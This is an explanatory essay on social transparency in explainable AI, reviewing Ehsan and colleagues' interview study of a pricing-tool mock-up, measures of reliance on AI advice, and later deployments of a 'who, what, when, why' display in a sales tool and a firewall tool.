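# Social transparency: showing users how other people used and judged an AI system

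## Why other people's use of an AI was proposed as part of its explanation

Social transparency is a proposal from explainable AI, the branch of research that tries to make the workings or decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Besides the usual account of how a system reached its output, it shows users how other people judged the system and who did what with its recommendation, when, and why. *Expanding Explainability* (2021), by Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, proposed it for workplaces where many people consult the same tool, and explored the idea in interviews with 29 people who use or build AI systems. Workplace teams later tried such a display in a sales tool and a firewall tool.

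Ehsan and colleagues begin with an imagined seller at a cloud software company who has to prepare a bid for a large financial institution, using the company's well-tested AI tool for recommending prices. Unsure whether to trust the recommended price, the seller checks visualisations of the model's decision process and a description of how it arrived at the figure. Both seem sound, so the seller submits the bid, but the client picks a competitor. The model may have been accurate and its explanation complete, but the bid failed because of something neither covered, such as the client's internal budget, a regulation, or a pandemic that had changed everyone's plans. Other sellers who had already worked with the tool's prices might have known about such factors.

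This case is invented, though it was inspired by incidents that interviewees described. A single lost bid also proves little, since even a well-chosen price can lose. The case is useful because it isolates a kind of failure that no further detail about the model would have prevented.

### Reliance, and how to count it

The seller was making an AI-assisted decision, in which an AI recommends and a person decides. The seller had first read a model explanation, an account of how the AI reached an output. It often lists the factors that most influenced the output, which for a price might include the cost of the product and the seller's sales quota.

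Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's recommendation. People's stated attitudes don't reliably predict it, because someone can say they distrust a tool and still accept whatever it recommends. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its recommendation when it is right.

Suppose a pricing tool makes 20 recommendations, 15 of them right and 5 wrong. One seller follows 12 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones, so the reliance rate is 15 in 20, or 75%. Under-reliance is 3 in 15 (20%), because the seller rejected three good prices, and over-reliance is 3 in 5 (60%), because the seller accepted three bad ones. The seller responded well 14 times, accepting 12 good prices and rejecting 2 bad ones. A colleague who accepts every recommendation unread has 0% under-reliance and 100% over-reliance, but responds well 15 times, once more than the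 seller who tried to judge the prices.

Users can score well overall without exercising any judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, notes that users who accept every suggestion from an accurate system may perform well but are merely complying. Its definition of appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

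Trust calibration means matching a user's trust to how reliable the AI is, either overall or in a particular case. A user's trust can be calibrated in one way but not the other. For example, a seller may know that the tool is right about three times in four but have no idea whether today's price is wrong.

### What model explanations do on their own

A model explanation is supposed to help the user judge today's price. If the listed factors look wrong for this client, the user has grounds to reject the price. By 2021, research had already cast doubt on whether explanations help in this way. In the studies that Ehsan and colleagues reviewed, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier, gave people very little help in evaluating the model. Data scientists frequently misused popular interpretability tools, and some explanations led users to overestimate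 what a system could do.

Recent experiments have not been much more encouraging about explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications and was right in 75% of cases. Some participants also got explanations in ordinary language. These made people's decisions more accurate by leading them to follow the AI more, whether its advice was right or wrong. Because the AI was usually right, this helped overall even if nobody got better at picking out the bad recommendations. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations added nothing to the effect of showing the prediction alone.

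*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation of why this happens. Its 200 participants classified twelve cars as worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw explanations made with SHAP, a method that varies a model's inputs, observes how the output changes, and credits each input with a share of the result. The researchers had tampered with the data so that the AI was right only half the time. Participants who found the AI more transparent switched more often from a correct first judgement to a wrong recommendation, and also from a wrong judgement to a correct recommendation. They also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more switches from right to wrong.

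An explanation could plausibly work as a kind of endorsement, but the evidence for this is less direct than the experimental design might suggest. Receiving explanations correlated only weakly with switching (0.04 for helpful switches and 0.11 for harmful ones, neither distinguishable from zero in a sample of that size). The stronger links depend on a questionnaire given after the twelve tasks, and participants may have described the AI as clear and competent because they had just followed it several times.

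None of this shows that colleagues' experience would do better. In the car experiments, most of the relevant facts were on the screen, but people failed to use them to catch errors. In the story of the lost bid, the relevant facts were not in the system at all. Supplying missing facts may not help a user who cannot spot a mistake in the facts already there.

### The argument for a wider explanation

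Ehsan and colleagues define an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Someone looking at an AI's recommendation usually wants to know why they should accept it. Part of the answer lies in the model, in the factors it used and the weight it gave them. But part may lie in the organisation and its surroundings, such as what the client can afford, what the law permits in that market, or what the company is willing to do to keep a customer. If so, even a well-designed display of the model alone leaves out part of the answer.

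According to the interviews, much of the knowledge missing from the model is tacit, specific to one client or constantly changing, so nobody can write it into an algorithm in advance. Adding the client's budget to the model's inputs, or keeping a decent client database, would therefore supply only some of it. More may be in the record of what other people did with the AI, such as a one-sentence reason from a colleague who refused the tool's price last month. Ehsan and colleagues also point to earlier research on how organisations use machine learning, in which people in different roles often made sense of a model together by comparing their mental pictures of it.

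The value of showing users their colleagues' decisions seems to depend on the workplace. When the factor missing from the model is stable and someone already records it, adding it to the model is simpler and saves every user from reading through those decisions. The case for showing them is strongest when exceptions are many and short-lived, and the people who know about them do not maintain the model.

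### Is this an explanation of the AI at all?

An obvious objection is that other people's use of an AI does not explain the AI. Suppose the tool recommends charging $100, and a colleague's note says the client has frozen its budget. The note helps the user decide whether to charge $100, but it has no bearing on how the model computed that figure. On this view, the display offers useful advice or context, but calling it an explanation of the AI confuses the user's decision with the model's computation.

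Ehsan and colleagues argue that people make sense of an AI system partly by opening the black box and partly by looking at "who is around the box" and at the conditions under which an organisation uses it. They concede that organisational context may at first seem irrelevant to explaining the system, but they see that impression as the problem, because it comes from limiting explanation to the algorithm.

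The reply depends on defining an explanation broadly, as whatever answers the user's why-question about a decision that involves an AI. Colleagues' reasons qualify under that definition, but not if an explanation has to be an account of what produced the output. No experiment will settle which definition to adopt. The broad one has some precedent, because researchers in explainable AI already accept "post-hoc" explanations, which justify an output without revealing how the model works inside, for instance by showing similar examples. But those explanations are still about the model's output, whereas a note on a frozen budget is about the client.

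The objection to calling that kind of note an "explanation" looks right insofar as the word matters. It does matter in one way, because a user who mistakes a colleague's good reason for the AI's own will credit the tool with knowledge it does not have, and may therefore trust it on the next case. Ehsan and colleagues come close to granting this late in their paper, where they suggest that it may be desirable to keep the two parts of the display explicitly separate. The technical part would show how the AI arrived at its output, and the social part would offer further support for the recommendation or caution against it. Their interviewees had strong opinions about being able to "know how and where to place the trust". If the two parts are kept separate, most of the remaining dispute is about whether to call the social part an explanation.

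### Older ideas about making people visible to one another

The idea of showing users what others are doing predates the 2021 proposal and comes from research on collaborative software. In *Social Translucence* (2000), Erickson and Kellogg described a door in their IBM building that tended to hit people coming the other way. A sign asking people to open it slowly did little good. They argued that a glass window would work, for reasons that software designers could apply. The window makes the other person visible, and people notice a human figure more readily than a printed sign. It creates awareness, because I know you are there and have learned not to slam doors into people. It also creates accountability, because you know that I know you are there, so even if I do not care about hurting you, I can expect to answer for it.

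Erickson and Kellogg chose "translucent" over "transparent" because privacy and visibility conflict, and how people behave depends on who is watching. In an election, for example, voters should not have to answer to others for their votes, but the people who count the votes should answer to everyone. Erickson and Kellogg also thought that limits on what people can see are useful in themselves. In a crowded room, nobody can follow every conversation, so nobody can dominate them all.

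Two examples in their paper bear on the later proposal. In the first, accountants at a large firm said they would love to have a planned database of internal documents so that they could find out who had written them. Someone preparing a proposal for an oil company wanted to talk to people who had already worked with that client, since they would know the politics and history that usually stay out of the reports. The seller who lost the bid was in nearly the same position, though the accountants' case came two decades earlier and involved no AI. In the second example, a shopper hears a muttered "Aha!", sees a stranger take two bottles of wine from a nearly empty bin, and takes one too. Erickson and Kellogg offer this as an ordinary case of people making good use of social information, and they list imitation and peer pressure among the things that translucent systems should make easier. That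 may be harmless for people chatting online, but it is more awkward when the aim is to help someone judge whether an AI is right, because the person being copied, like the stranger in the shop, may know nothing about the subject.

The questions in the 2021 design resemble an earlier checklist in Gutwin and Greenberg's *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (2001). Gutwin and Greenberg studied small groups, typically two to five people, working at the same time on a shared surface such as an electronic whiteboard. They defined workspace awareness as an up-to-the-moment understanding of how another person is interacting with that surface, and broke it down into who, what, where, when and how. The questions about the present include who is taking part, what they are doing and where they are looking. Those about the past include how an object came to be in its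 current state and when an event happened. The framework has no separate "why", although "what" includes the goal that a current action is part of. They had in mind activities like drawing, arranging and assembling, and explicitly did not treat decision-making as a primary task for the framework.

The term "social transparency" comes from *Social transparency in networked information exchange* (Stuart, Dabbish and colleagues, 2012). In Ehsan and colleagues' summary, its framework extends the earlier work from people dealing directly with a partner to people who observe others' dealings across a network. It divides what observers can see into three types and connects each with inferences they might draw. Identity transparency lets observers judge how similar someone is to them and makes that person more accountable. Content transparency lets them keep track of activity. Interaction transparency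 shows them how others deal with one another, which lets them learn a group's norms and work out who is connected to whom. Stuart and colleagues then considered how such inferences go on to affect the group as a whole.

### What changed in 2021

Ehsan and colleagues kept the term "social transparency" but changed its purpose. In the earlier work, seeing what others did was meant to help people cooperate. Here, users see how their coworkers dealt with an AI system to help them understand its recommendation and decide what to do about it. They also expect some effect on how coworkers get along, but this is secondary.

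Stuart and colleagues described features that were already widespread in collaborative software. Nothing comparable was standard in AI tools, so Ehsan and colleagues invented a design and asked people to imagine using it. Their paper therefore offers hypotheses about the design's effects, and they say readers should treat its findings as formative, not as an evaluation.

The display also included the "why", a free-text comment by the person who had made the earlier decision. This is the part of the display most clearly aimed at explanation, and also the hardest to collect, because software can log who accepted a price and when, but not the reason. Two people at a shared whiteboard can ask each other what they are doing, while a seller reading an entry from last spring has only what the colleague wrote down.

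## The four kinds of information and the interview study that tested them

The four questions in the display came from a drawing exercise. Ehsan and colleagues wrote short scenarios about cybersecurity, hiring, healthcare and sales. In each scenario, someone receives a recommendation from an AI and wonders why they should accept it. The researchers took the scenarios to four workshops with a total of 21 people from eight technology companies, who used such systems or had some other stake in them. The participants sketched what the screen might look like and discussed what they would want to know about the system's other users if they were using it themselves.

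Some of the participants' first suggestions were to show who else had received a recommendation and what had happened to those people afterwards. Their many ideas converged on what they named the "4W": who did what with the AI, when, and why. They wanted the "why" to be open text so that it could capture the nuances of a decision. The first author, Upol Ehsan, recalled in a podcast interview with The Gradient, a digital magazine about AI, that the team had also considered a "how" and a "where", but was looking for the smallest useful set to avoid overwhelming people.

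The four questions come from what people who work with AI systems said they would want to know. That is a sensible way to begin a design, but people can want information that doesn't improve their decisions. A seller might want to see a director's approval of a discount because the director knows the client, or because nobody will then blame the seller for offering the same discount. The workshops could not separate these motives, and both appear again in the interviews.

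Ehsan and colleagues then chose the sales scenario, which workshop participants from other fields could follow easily, and turned it into a mock-up of a screen with no working AI behind it. This method, scenario-based design, replaces the system with a story about someone using it to do a task. Ehsan told The Gradient that the alternative is to spend months building something and then find out that it isn't very useful. In four pilot studies, the team found that three colleagues' entries gave enough variety without overwhelming the reader. The whole screen was still too cluttered when shown at once, so they decided to reveal it one block at a time.

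### The pricing screen

The participant plays a salesperson who has to offer a client called Scout Inc. a good price for access-management software, which controls who can get into each of a company's systems.

The first block contains the AI's recommendation, $100 per account per month, and a model explanation listing the factors behind it. According to Ehsan's article in The Gradient, these included the salesperson's quota, what similar customers had paid, and the product's cost to the company, which set the minimum price. The team modelled the explanation on real pricing tools and consulted experts about the price. The block contains nothing about other users, and Ehsan regarded it as the state of the art at the time.

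The second block briefly summarizes how many teammates had received the recommendation and how many had sold at the recommended price. Later descriptions of it differ. Ehsan told The Gradient that only one colleague in ten had sold at the AI's price. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) reprints the screen and describes the block as showing that more than 65% of the seller's peers had rejected the recommendation. Both could be true if some colleagues quoted the AI's price and lost the sale, since they would count as neither refusals nor sales. Someone who reads only that few people sold at $100 can't tell whether the others rejected the price themselves or quoted it and had the client reject it.

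The remaining three blocks are entries from colleagues who had dealt with Scout before, on similar products. Each shows the colleague's name, photograph and job title, the date, whether the colleague accepted or rejected the AI's price, a comment giving the reasons, and whether the sale went through. The "what" in the four questions therefore covers both an action and an outcome.

One of the three is Jess, a sales director, who rejected the AI's price and made the sale. In a comment, Jess cited Covid-19 and the risk of losing a profitable long-term customer, and disclosed an offer 10% below cost. Ehsan called this comment one of the most important on the screen. Another colleague, Jeff, made the most recent entry.

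Jess's entry combines a senior title, a successful sale, a price below the floor in the AI's explanation, and a reason, the pandemic, that participants were themselves living through in 2020. If a participant cuts the price after reading it, any of these could be responsible. The pandemic is also something the pricing model could not have taken into account. Ehsan and colleagues wanted entries that would show a range of relevant context. Such entries help participants discuss the display, but they also test it on a very favourable case.

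### Who took part and what they did

The researchers wanted to interview sellers, who would be the users of such a tool, and people from other fields, who could say whether the idea would work outside sales. Participants had to have used, designed or developed an AI system that several people used. The team recruited 29 people from six companies, first through notices in company chat channels and then through the participants' own contacts. Sellers had little time to spare, and Ehsan and colleagues count only eight sellers and 21 others, though their list of participants marks a ninth person, who worked in data analytics, as a seller. Among the others, eleven worked in cybersecurity and five in healthcare.

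Four of the five healthcare participants were designers, and the fifth was a doctor who also worked as a data scientist. The paper's evidence about what oncologists and radiologists want from an AI is therefore mostly second-hand, based on what designers think those doctors want. The designers all had several years' experience in the field and may well be right.

The video interviews lasted 58 minutes on average and began with a discussion of the AI tools participants already used, before anyone had seen the mock-up. A senior salesperson complained that a pricing tool's explanations consisted of a confidence level and "gibberish that the engineers will understand", and said the tool was usable only because other sellers had supplied the background. A participant from a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks, said that colleagues often make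 no changes in response to the AI's advice because they don't know what is happening elsewhere in the organisation, and one change can affect distant parts of it.

These complaints are some of the study's better evidence that people need more than a model explanation, because the participants were describing tools they really used, before anyone had offered them a solution. But the researchers picked these participants because their AI systems were shared by many users, so the complaints can't show how common the problem is.

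Participants next saw the pricing screen. Once they understood the first block, the interviewer asked what price they would offer and how confident they were, from 1 to 10. The interviewer then revealed the summary and the three entries in turn, while participants thought aloud, and cleared up any misunderstandings. Participants gave their top three reactions to the new features, good or bad. They then named a final price and confidence level, and ranked the four kinds of information by importance.

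In the next part, the interviewer defined social transparency for the participants, introduced some vocabulary for it, and asked how it might work in their own field. The participants then ranked the four kinds of information again with that field in mind. The interviews ended with a discussion of possible harms and of how the display might affect explainability. Two authors separately labelled what they found in the recordings, then compared their labels until they agreed.

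### What happened to the numbers

The table gives participants' average answers before and after they saw the social part of the screen. It includes the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary around the average.

| | After the AI's price and reasons | After the colleagues' entries |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.7 | $73.8 |
| Standard deviation of price | $57.2 | $15.8 |
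| Mean confidence (1 to 10) | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Standard deviation of confidence | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Of the 29 participants, 26 lowered their price and 24 became more confident.

The standard deviation in the first row, $57, is oddly large for a question with $100 printed on the screen, though. Ehsan told The Gradient that most people found the AI's price reasonable at that stage. If so, a few very high answers probably account for the spread. For example, if 28 participants had said $100 and one had said $410, the mean would be $110.7 and the standard deviation about $57.6, almost exactly what Ehsan and colleagues report. The real answers were surely more varied than that, but most of the participants did not sell software, and one or two may well have had little idea what it costs.

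Much of the sharp narrowing in the spread may therefore come from one or two people whose prices moved closer to the others'. The typical participant may have cut the price by about $26, from $100 to $74, which is still a big discount but smaller than the $37 difference between the means.

The ranks show a clear gap between the top pair and the bottom pair, but little difference within each pair. The mean rank was 1.90 for "what", 1.97 for "why", 3.03 for "who" and 3.10 for "when", with 1 as the most important. The paper's summary table lists these as first, second, third and fourth place. With 29 participants, the rank totals for "what" and "why" were 55 and 57, so the two would have tied if one person who ranked "what" just above "why" had swapped them. The same goes for "who" and "when", with totals of 88 and 90. Ehsan recalled in The Gradient that everyone said they couldn't live without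 the "what", but that can't be literally right, since its mean rank would then have been 1.

When explaining their rankings, participants said they used the "what" as a snapshot to decide whether to read further. One said "the outcome should be a TL;DR", with the reasons available to anyone interested. The date helped them decide which earlier decision deserved more weight, so it was useful only when they had earlier decisions to compare. Some wanted the name so that they could contact the person. Others cared more about the job title, because it affected how much they trusted the person's judgement.

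According to Ehsan and colleagues, the order held when participants ranked the same items for their own fields. Dropping the "who" from a design on this basis would still be risky. Participants ranked what they thought mattered to them, and someone who ranks a director's title third may still be swayed by it without realizing.

### Better judgement or copying

Ehsan and colleagues suggest that the information helped participants set their price "more cautiously" and feel more confident. "Cautiously" is a strange word here, because a lower price reduces the risk of losing the client but not the risk of losing money, and someone who follows Jess in selling below cost loses money on every account.

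The larger problem is that all 29 participants saw the same screen in the same order. There was no control group, such as people who reviewed the AI's reasons a second time and then named a new price. Some participants may have changed their answer because someone asked again. The interviewer had also just walked them through a new feature and asked for their reactions, which probably made it harder for them to say that the feature had made no difference.

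The scenario also had no correct price, because Scout Inc. is fictional and nobody can say whether it would have signed at $74 or been just as willing to sign at $100. Participants clearly relied less on the AI by the end, but the scenario could not show whether they had stopped over-relying on it or started under-relying on it.

The researchers invented a single set of comments, inspired by workshop discussions, and the parts that participants talked about most favored a lower price. Few colleagues had sold at the AI's price, and a director had gone below cost and won the sale. If the summary had shown nine in ten colleagues selling at $100, and Jess had written that Scout always complains and always pays, the average price would probably have stayed the same or risen. The fall in price shows how participants responded to these particular comments. It is much weaker evidence of what happens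 when a company shows its staff one another's decisions, since real decisions will support both higher and lower prices, and some will be bad.

The pattern in the table fits two different explanations. Participants may have learned that the client was under pressure and that the company was willing to pay to keep it, so a lower price made sense. People who receive the same useful facts should give more similar answers, and they have good reason to feel more confident. Alternatively, participants may have copied a director's decision. That would also make their answers more similar, and it would raise their confidence because agreeing with someone else is reassuring.

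The final numbers had a spread of nearly $16, so participants did not all copy the same number. But the screen showed three colleagues, and each participant could have stayed near any one of their numbers.

Participants' comments during the interviews are more informative than the averages, and they show both kinds of reasoning. A seller with more than ten years' experience understood why Scout had not paid the recommended price before, but argued that because Scout was now growing, the price should move back up towards a profitable one. This is a clear case of judgement, because the seller used a colleague's reason to argue against repeating the colleague's decision. A designer in cybersecurity seems to have reasoned in both ways, saying that the director's discount "gives [them] the permission to do the same" but also that there were now more variables to consider, including the pandemic.

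An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying the entries. Some participants would see the comments without names or titles, and others would see the names and outcomes without comments. Each case would need a known right answer, and the colleagues would have to be wrong in some cases. If participants followed a director as readily when the director was wrong as when the director was right, it would be hard to defend better judgement as the explanation.

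The rise in confidence has the same problem. It would be good news if it were larger for people whose prices were better, but there is no way to check this without a correct price. Participants rated confidence in their own decision, and several said their confidence in the AI had fallen. One security analyst felt "less confident on the AI but more in myself" because they could also draw on the team's instincts. That is reasonable, given that the entries showed the AI missing something important. But a person who had moved their trust from the AI to the group would feel the same way, whether or not the group deserved it.

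### Three levels of context

Ehsan and colleagues used the numbers to help guide their reading of the interviews, and did not intend them as the main support for their argument. The main result of that reading is a framework in which the display makes three levels of context visible (the AI, the decision and the organisation), each with a set of possible benefits.

At the level of the AI, users see what the system recommended in the past and what people did about it. This gives them some sense of its limits in practice. The cybersecurity designer called it "almost like a reality check". Another theme in the interviews was trusting the AI because trusted colleagues accept its recommendations, which one participant called "transitive trust". A participant with more than ten years in cybersecurity said that a senior analyst's choice could be decisive.

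Ehsan and colleagues connect these two effects to earlier research on how people judge the credibility of technology. That research distinguishes a central route, in which people work out how good the system is, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on quick cues such as seniority or what most others do. Ehsan and colleagues think both routes could support appropriate trust, and that the peripheral route could especially help new users because it is fast and easy. This seems to overrate the peripheral route. It raises trust in good and bad AIs alike unless the colleagues who accepted the recommendations had good reasons to, and new users are the least able to tell whether they did.

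At the level of the decision, users see the circumstances of earlier cases and some of the team's informal know-how, called "crew knowledge" in the study. They can learn about factors missing from the model and reason by analogy, comparing the present client with a past one and adjusting for the differences. The experienced seller's remark about Scout's growth is an example.

They also get social validation, the reassurance that a decision is acceptable because others have made a similar one. This mattered so much to participants partly because employers required most of them to use their AI systems, and contesting the AI often meant time-consuming reports and a manual review. One security analyst described people's fear of having to explain, after an attack, that they had blindly followed the machine. If at least one other person has done something similar, the analyst said, "you are safe",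 because the risk is no longer yours alone.

Seeing a precedent on the screen may give someone who has correctly seen that the AI is wrong, but is too frightened to say so, the courage to speak up. But it can reassure someone who is mistaken just as well, because the analyst described being protected from blame, and two people who make the same mistake also share the blame.

The organisational level covers norms and values, along with a record of decisions that auditors or investigators could follow. As one analyst said, norms are often not in any rule book. Some participants concluded from Jess's discount that selling below cost was acceptable, and one concluded that the company values its relationships with clients. These are sensible guesses, and a new employee might learn a lot from a few dozen such entries, but a single entry could easily mislead them. Jess is a director who was trying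 to keep a prized customer during a pandemic, and a junior seller probably wouldn't be allowed to offer the same discount in normal times.

### Finding the person who knows

Expertise location, or finding out whom to ask, seems to be the organisational benefit that depends least on the quality of the comments. A comment of a sentence or two will often leave out important details, but if there is a name next to it, the reader can contact that person. Several participants reacted to the screen this way. A seller wanted to call Jeff, who had the most recent entry, to "find out what's going on", and a designer wanted to know who had been driving the sale.

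Researchers have long distinguished two kinds of software for sharing knowledge at work. Repositories store what people have written down so that others can look it up. Other systems help users find the right person and talk to them. Researchers gradually shifted their emphasis from repositories to finding people, because much of what experienced workers know is tacit and never gets written down. The pricing screen does a little of both, since each entry contains a small document and points to its author.

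Ehsan and colleagues think that, with repeated use, these pointers could grow into a transactive memory system, a term from psychology and organisational research for the way a group stores knowledge across its members. No member has to know everything, as long as members know who knows what. In a sales team, for example, sellers might keep seeing the same few names beside the difficult clients and learn, without trying to, who handles banks and who handles hospitals. When a bank comes up, they can ask the right person, and nobody has had to write a manual. Leonardi, who studied social media inside companies, used the term "ambient awareness" for picking up who knows what, and who knows whom, from seeing others communicate. Over time, the group's members may also come to share a way of approaching decisions, which some researchers call a collective mind and associate with better performance.

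Participants recognised much of this. One described institutional memory as essential knowledge that is never written down and is found "in the grapevines", which makes it hard to train newcomers. A data scientist in a remote security team said the team already kept a shared collection of tips about particular clients, and that colleagues message one another to ask what they did with the AI's alerts. Another participant in the same field said their team linked its incident reports to a chat channel with tagged comments, and that the mock-up reminded them of it. Another team kept a timeline of false alarms by hand.

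These habits are more persuasive than the participants' praise for the mock-up, because people had built rough versions of the display for themselves with no researcher present. But if a chat channel and a list of tips already meet most of the need, what would the display add? The data scientist said that nobody would take the time to move between separate places, so the human and technical information need to appear side by side. This is plausible, and a company could easily test it.

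The study did not test expertise location or transactive memory. Jeff was fictional, so no participant could contact him, and a shared memory could not form in a 58-minute interview with one person. Ehsan and colleagues write only of what the display "could" bring about "over time". These effects would also depend on the people named staying with the company, remembering the case and being willing to take the call. The display would have to include their names, but several participants wanted to replace names with general profiles.

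### How far the idea carries over

Participants from other fields could easily imagine the display in their own work. Those in cybersecurity thought of systems where an analyst decides whether to escalate an alert. The AI raises many false alarms, and newcomers tend to escalate everything for fear of missing something. Seeing how colleagues had handled similar alerts might reassure them. One analyst also hoped that local comments could help when a system trained on North American data was used for a client elsewhere, where the laws and ideas of what counts as a threat are different.

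In healthcare, a designer compared the entries to a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists discuss hard cases and agree on a treatment. The comparison overstates what the display offers, because doctors on a tumour board all consider the same patient and can question one another. Entries in a display would concern other patients, and a reader would have to judge how similar those patients were to their own. A manager in human resources was more doubtful about the idea, because bias and cherry-picking do more damage in hiring.

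By this stage, participants had heard the researchers' definition of social transparency and gone through an example in which it worked well. Their enthusiasm is evidence that people can understand the idea and find uses for it, but it is only weak evidence of how the display would perform in a hospital.

Participants also saw practical problems. Three hundred entries would be much harder to read than three, and busy clinicians would not want a constant stream of them. Participants proposed summaries, statistics, or a display that appears only on request. Comments would vary in quality ("not all whys are created equal") and might reveal a client's confidential information. Participants also worried about groupthink, privacy, and whether anyone would make the effort to write comments. Ehsan and colleagues add that developers update AI systems, so an entry may record a colleague's response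 to an earlier version. They suggest flagging such differences. None of these problems could arise in the mock-up, because the researchers had chosen three relevant, readable entries in advance.

### From possible effects to reported ones

In 2021, Ehsan and colleagues wrote that social transparency could "potentially" calibrate trust in AI and improve decisions. They called their findings formative, acknowledged that their data depended on the scenario they had written, and asked for research on how trust changes over longer use.

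Ehsan and Riedl later described the same work in firmer terms. They call it a study of real-world AI users which found that the four kinds of information "helped people calibrate their trust in the AI's performance" and that the visible organisational context enabled better collective action. The participants were real AI users, but the tool, the client and the colleagues were invented. Many participants said they had adjusted their trust, and there is no reason to doubt them. But the AI in the mock-up made only one recommendation, at a price the researchers chose, so it had no actual reliability for their trust to match.

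## What happened when a sales tool and a firewall tool added the display

Two large companies later added a working version of the display to AI tools that their employees had been ignoring. In *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023) call the pricing tool Kuro and the firewall management tool Atlas, both invented names. At each company, use of the tool rose from a small minority of employees to roughly nine in ten. Unlike the mock-up in the interviews, these tools made real recommendations, some of them wrong, so it was possible to test whether the display helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

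### Why sellers ignored Kuro

A Fortune 100 technology company spent $5 million on Kuro, an AI pricing tool, and introduced it to its sales staff as a "virtual experienced peer who is always there". A typical sale was worth between $500,000 and $2 million, and a price above the client's budget could lose the company the sale and years of later business. Ehsan and colleagues report that Kuro was 90% accurate. Its model explanation listed the three most important factors behind each price and gave a confidence score. Yet only 10% of sellers used Kuro, and only 2% of those found it useful.

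The 90% accuracy figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define an accurate price. If the figure describes how often Kuro came close to the final price in past deals, a seller could follow an "accurate" recommendation and still charge too little, because a client who signs at $1 million might also have signed at $1.1 million.

The company recruited one of the paper's authors, who worked with the company for a year. In interviews and workshops, sellers gave several reasons for ignoring Kuro. Experienced sellers felt they "knew better". Less experienced sellers tended to see Kuro as "godlike" and trust it too much, but they also felt they weren't in a position to disagree with it, so they avoided using it.

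Sellers who overrode Kuro's price also faced audits and escalations, and new sellers had no idea what changes would be acceptable. The confidence score didn't help much. "Confidence with respect to what?" one seller asked. Kuro's designers had also assumed that one person would work alone with the AI, but a team of about five usually served each client, and many sellers walked over to a colleague to ask. Some of the hostility came from sellers seeing the technical staff as "invaders" who wanted to automate them out of their jobs, and had nothing to do with explanations.

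A record of colleagues' decisions could help with some of this, though it could not shorten an audit. It could, for example, show a new seller how far a senior colleague had moved from Kuro's price on a similar deal.

### The spreadsheet and the built-in display

Sellers said they wanted to know how others had acted on Kuro's recommendations, and the researchers tested the idea with a shared spreadsheet before proposing any engineering work. They asked sellers to pin the spreadsheet in their chat channel. For each borderline recommendation, a seller entered its ID, whether they had accepted or rejected it, and a tweet-length reason. Within a week the spreadsheet had more than 400 entries, and sellers had begun adding "+1" to comments they found useful. The share of sellers who used Kuro rose from 10% to 42%.

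This is probably the most convincing result from either company. The spreadsheet was a small change, and sellers quickly started using it even though they had to leave the software they were working in. They seem to have found it useful without knowing how the deals turned out. The researchers hadn't asked for outcomes, and sales of that size would rarely have closed within a week. In those first days, sellers were mostly learning what their colleagues had decided and why, which is what someone unsure which changes were acceptable would want to know.

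The jump needs some discounting, though, because asking sellers to fill in the spreadsheet also meant asking them to use the tool. They had to look at Kuro's price before they could record whether they accepted it. The paper also doesn't give the number of sellers, so the 400 entries could have come from most of them or from a few dozen enthusiasts.

The researchers then worked with the sellers to design a permanent version, which showed Kuro's recommendation and model explanation next to who had done what, when and why. Engagement reached 87%. Sellers said they understood Kuro better now that they could see its recommendations alongside what people had done with them. Ehsan and colleagues don't report whether the share of users who found Kuro useful rose from the earlier 2%, which would have been more informative than another engagement figure.

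They also don't report whether overriding Kuro still led to audits. If it did, the display brought many new users to a tool that was still much easier to follow than to override. The main worry is the less experienced sellers, who had avoided Kuro because they trusted it too much to override it. As long as they ignored it, they couldn't over-rely on it. Seeing senior colleagues reject its prices might have given them the confidence to disagree with it, but a long column of acceptances might equally have confirmed their belief that Kuro was godlike.

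### Atlas and the analyst who lost a job

A firewall controls what traffic can enter or leave a network, partly by opening and closing numbered channels called ports. People open ports and forget to close them, and each forgotten port gives attackers a possible way in. A Fortune 500 security company, whose clients were mostly banks, spent $10 million on Atlas, a tool to help its analysts deal with forgotten ports. Atlas had a stated accuracy of 92% and engagement of 2%.

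Ehsan described what appears to be the same project in an earlier article in The Gradient, *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*. The director of the company's team thought the team needed better models and better-written explanations, and had hired Ehsan to help.

The analysts complained instead that they would be blamed for the AI's mistakes. The company had fired one analyst, whom Ehsan and colleagues call Julie, for following a mistaken recommendation from Atlas to close some ports. The story was notorious among the analysts. A colleague said that if the AI was wrong, "my neck is on the line", and asked why anyone should trust something that had nothing to lose.

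Under those conditions, it made sense for analysts to ignore Atlas, even if its recommendations were right 92% of the time. An analyst had little to gain personally from following a correct recommendation and could lose their job for following a wrong one. A more accurate model would have reduced that risk but not removed it, and explaining how the model reached its output would not have changed who took the blame.

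The analysts helped design the new display, which differed from the 2021 mock-up. For "who", it gave a colleague's years of experience but not their name, to protect privacy. For "what", it showed whether the colleague had accepted a similar recommendation and whether doing so had dealt with the threat. For "when", it gave the dates of the decision and of the last update to Atlas's data, so a reader could tell if the colleague had been responding to an out-of-date system. For "why", the analysts agreed to replace open text with a standard template, which lost some nuance but made entries easier to compare.

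The company had bought the underlying model from a vendor and could not inspect it, which is common. The display is attractive in this situation because, as Ehsan and Riedl point out, a company can add this kind of information without changing the model, even when the model is a black box.

Engagement with Atlas was 93% a month after the display went live and averaged 94% over the next four months. If novelty had been the main attraction, use would probably have started to fall by then.

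### What else changed at Atlas

When managers learned that nobody at the company could see inside the model, they renegotiated the liability terms with the vendor, which reduced the burden on analysts. The analysts led an education campaign, and the company reformed its policies and revised its training so that new analysts would know the new terms and avoid what happened to Julie. Meanwhile, the researchers discovered that the company could update Atlas's data every year, not every three years as they had believed, and told the analysts.

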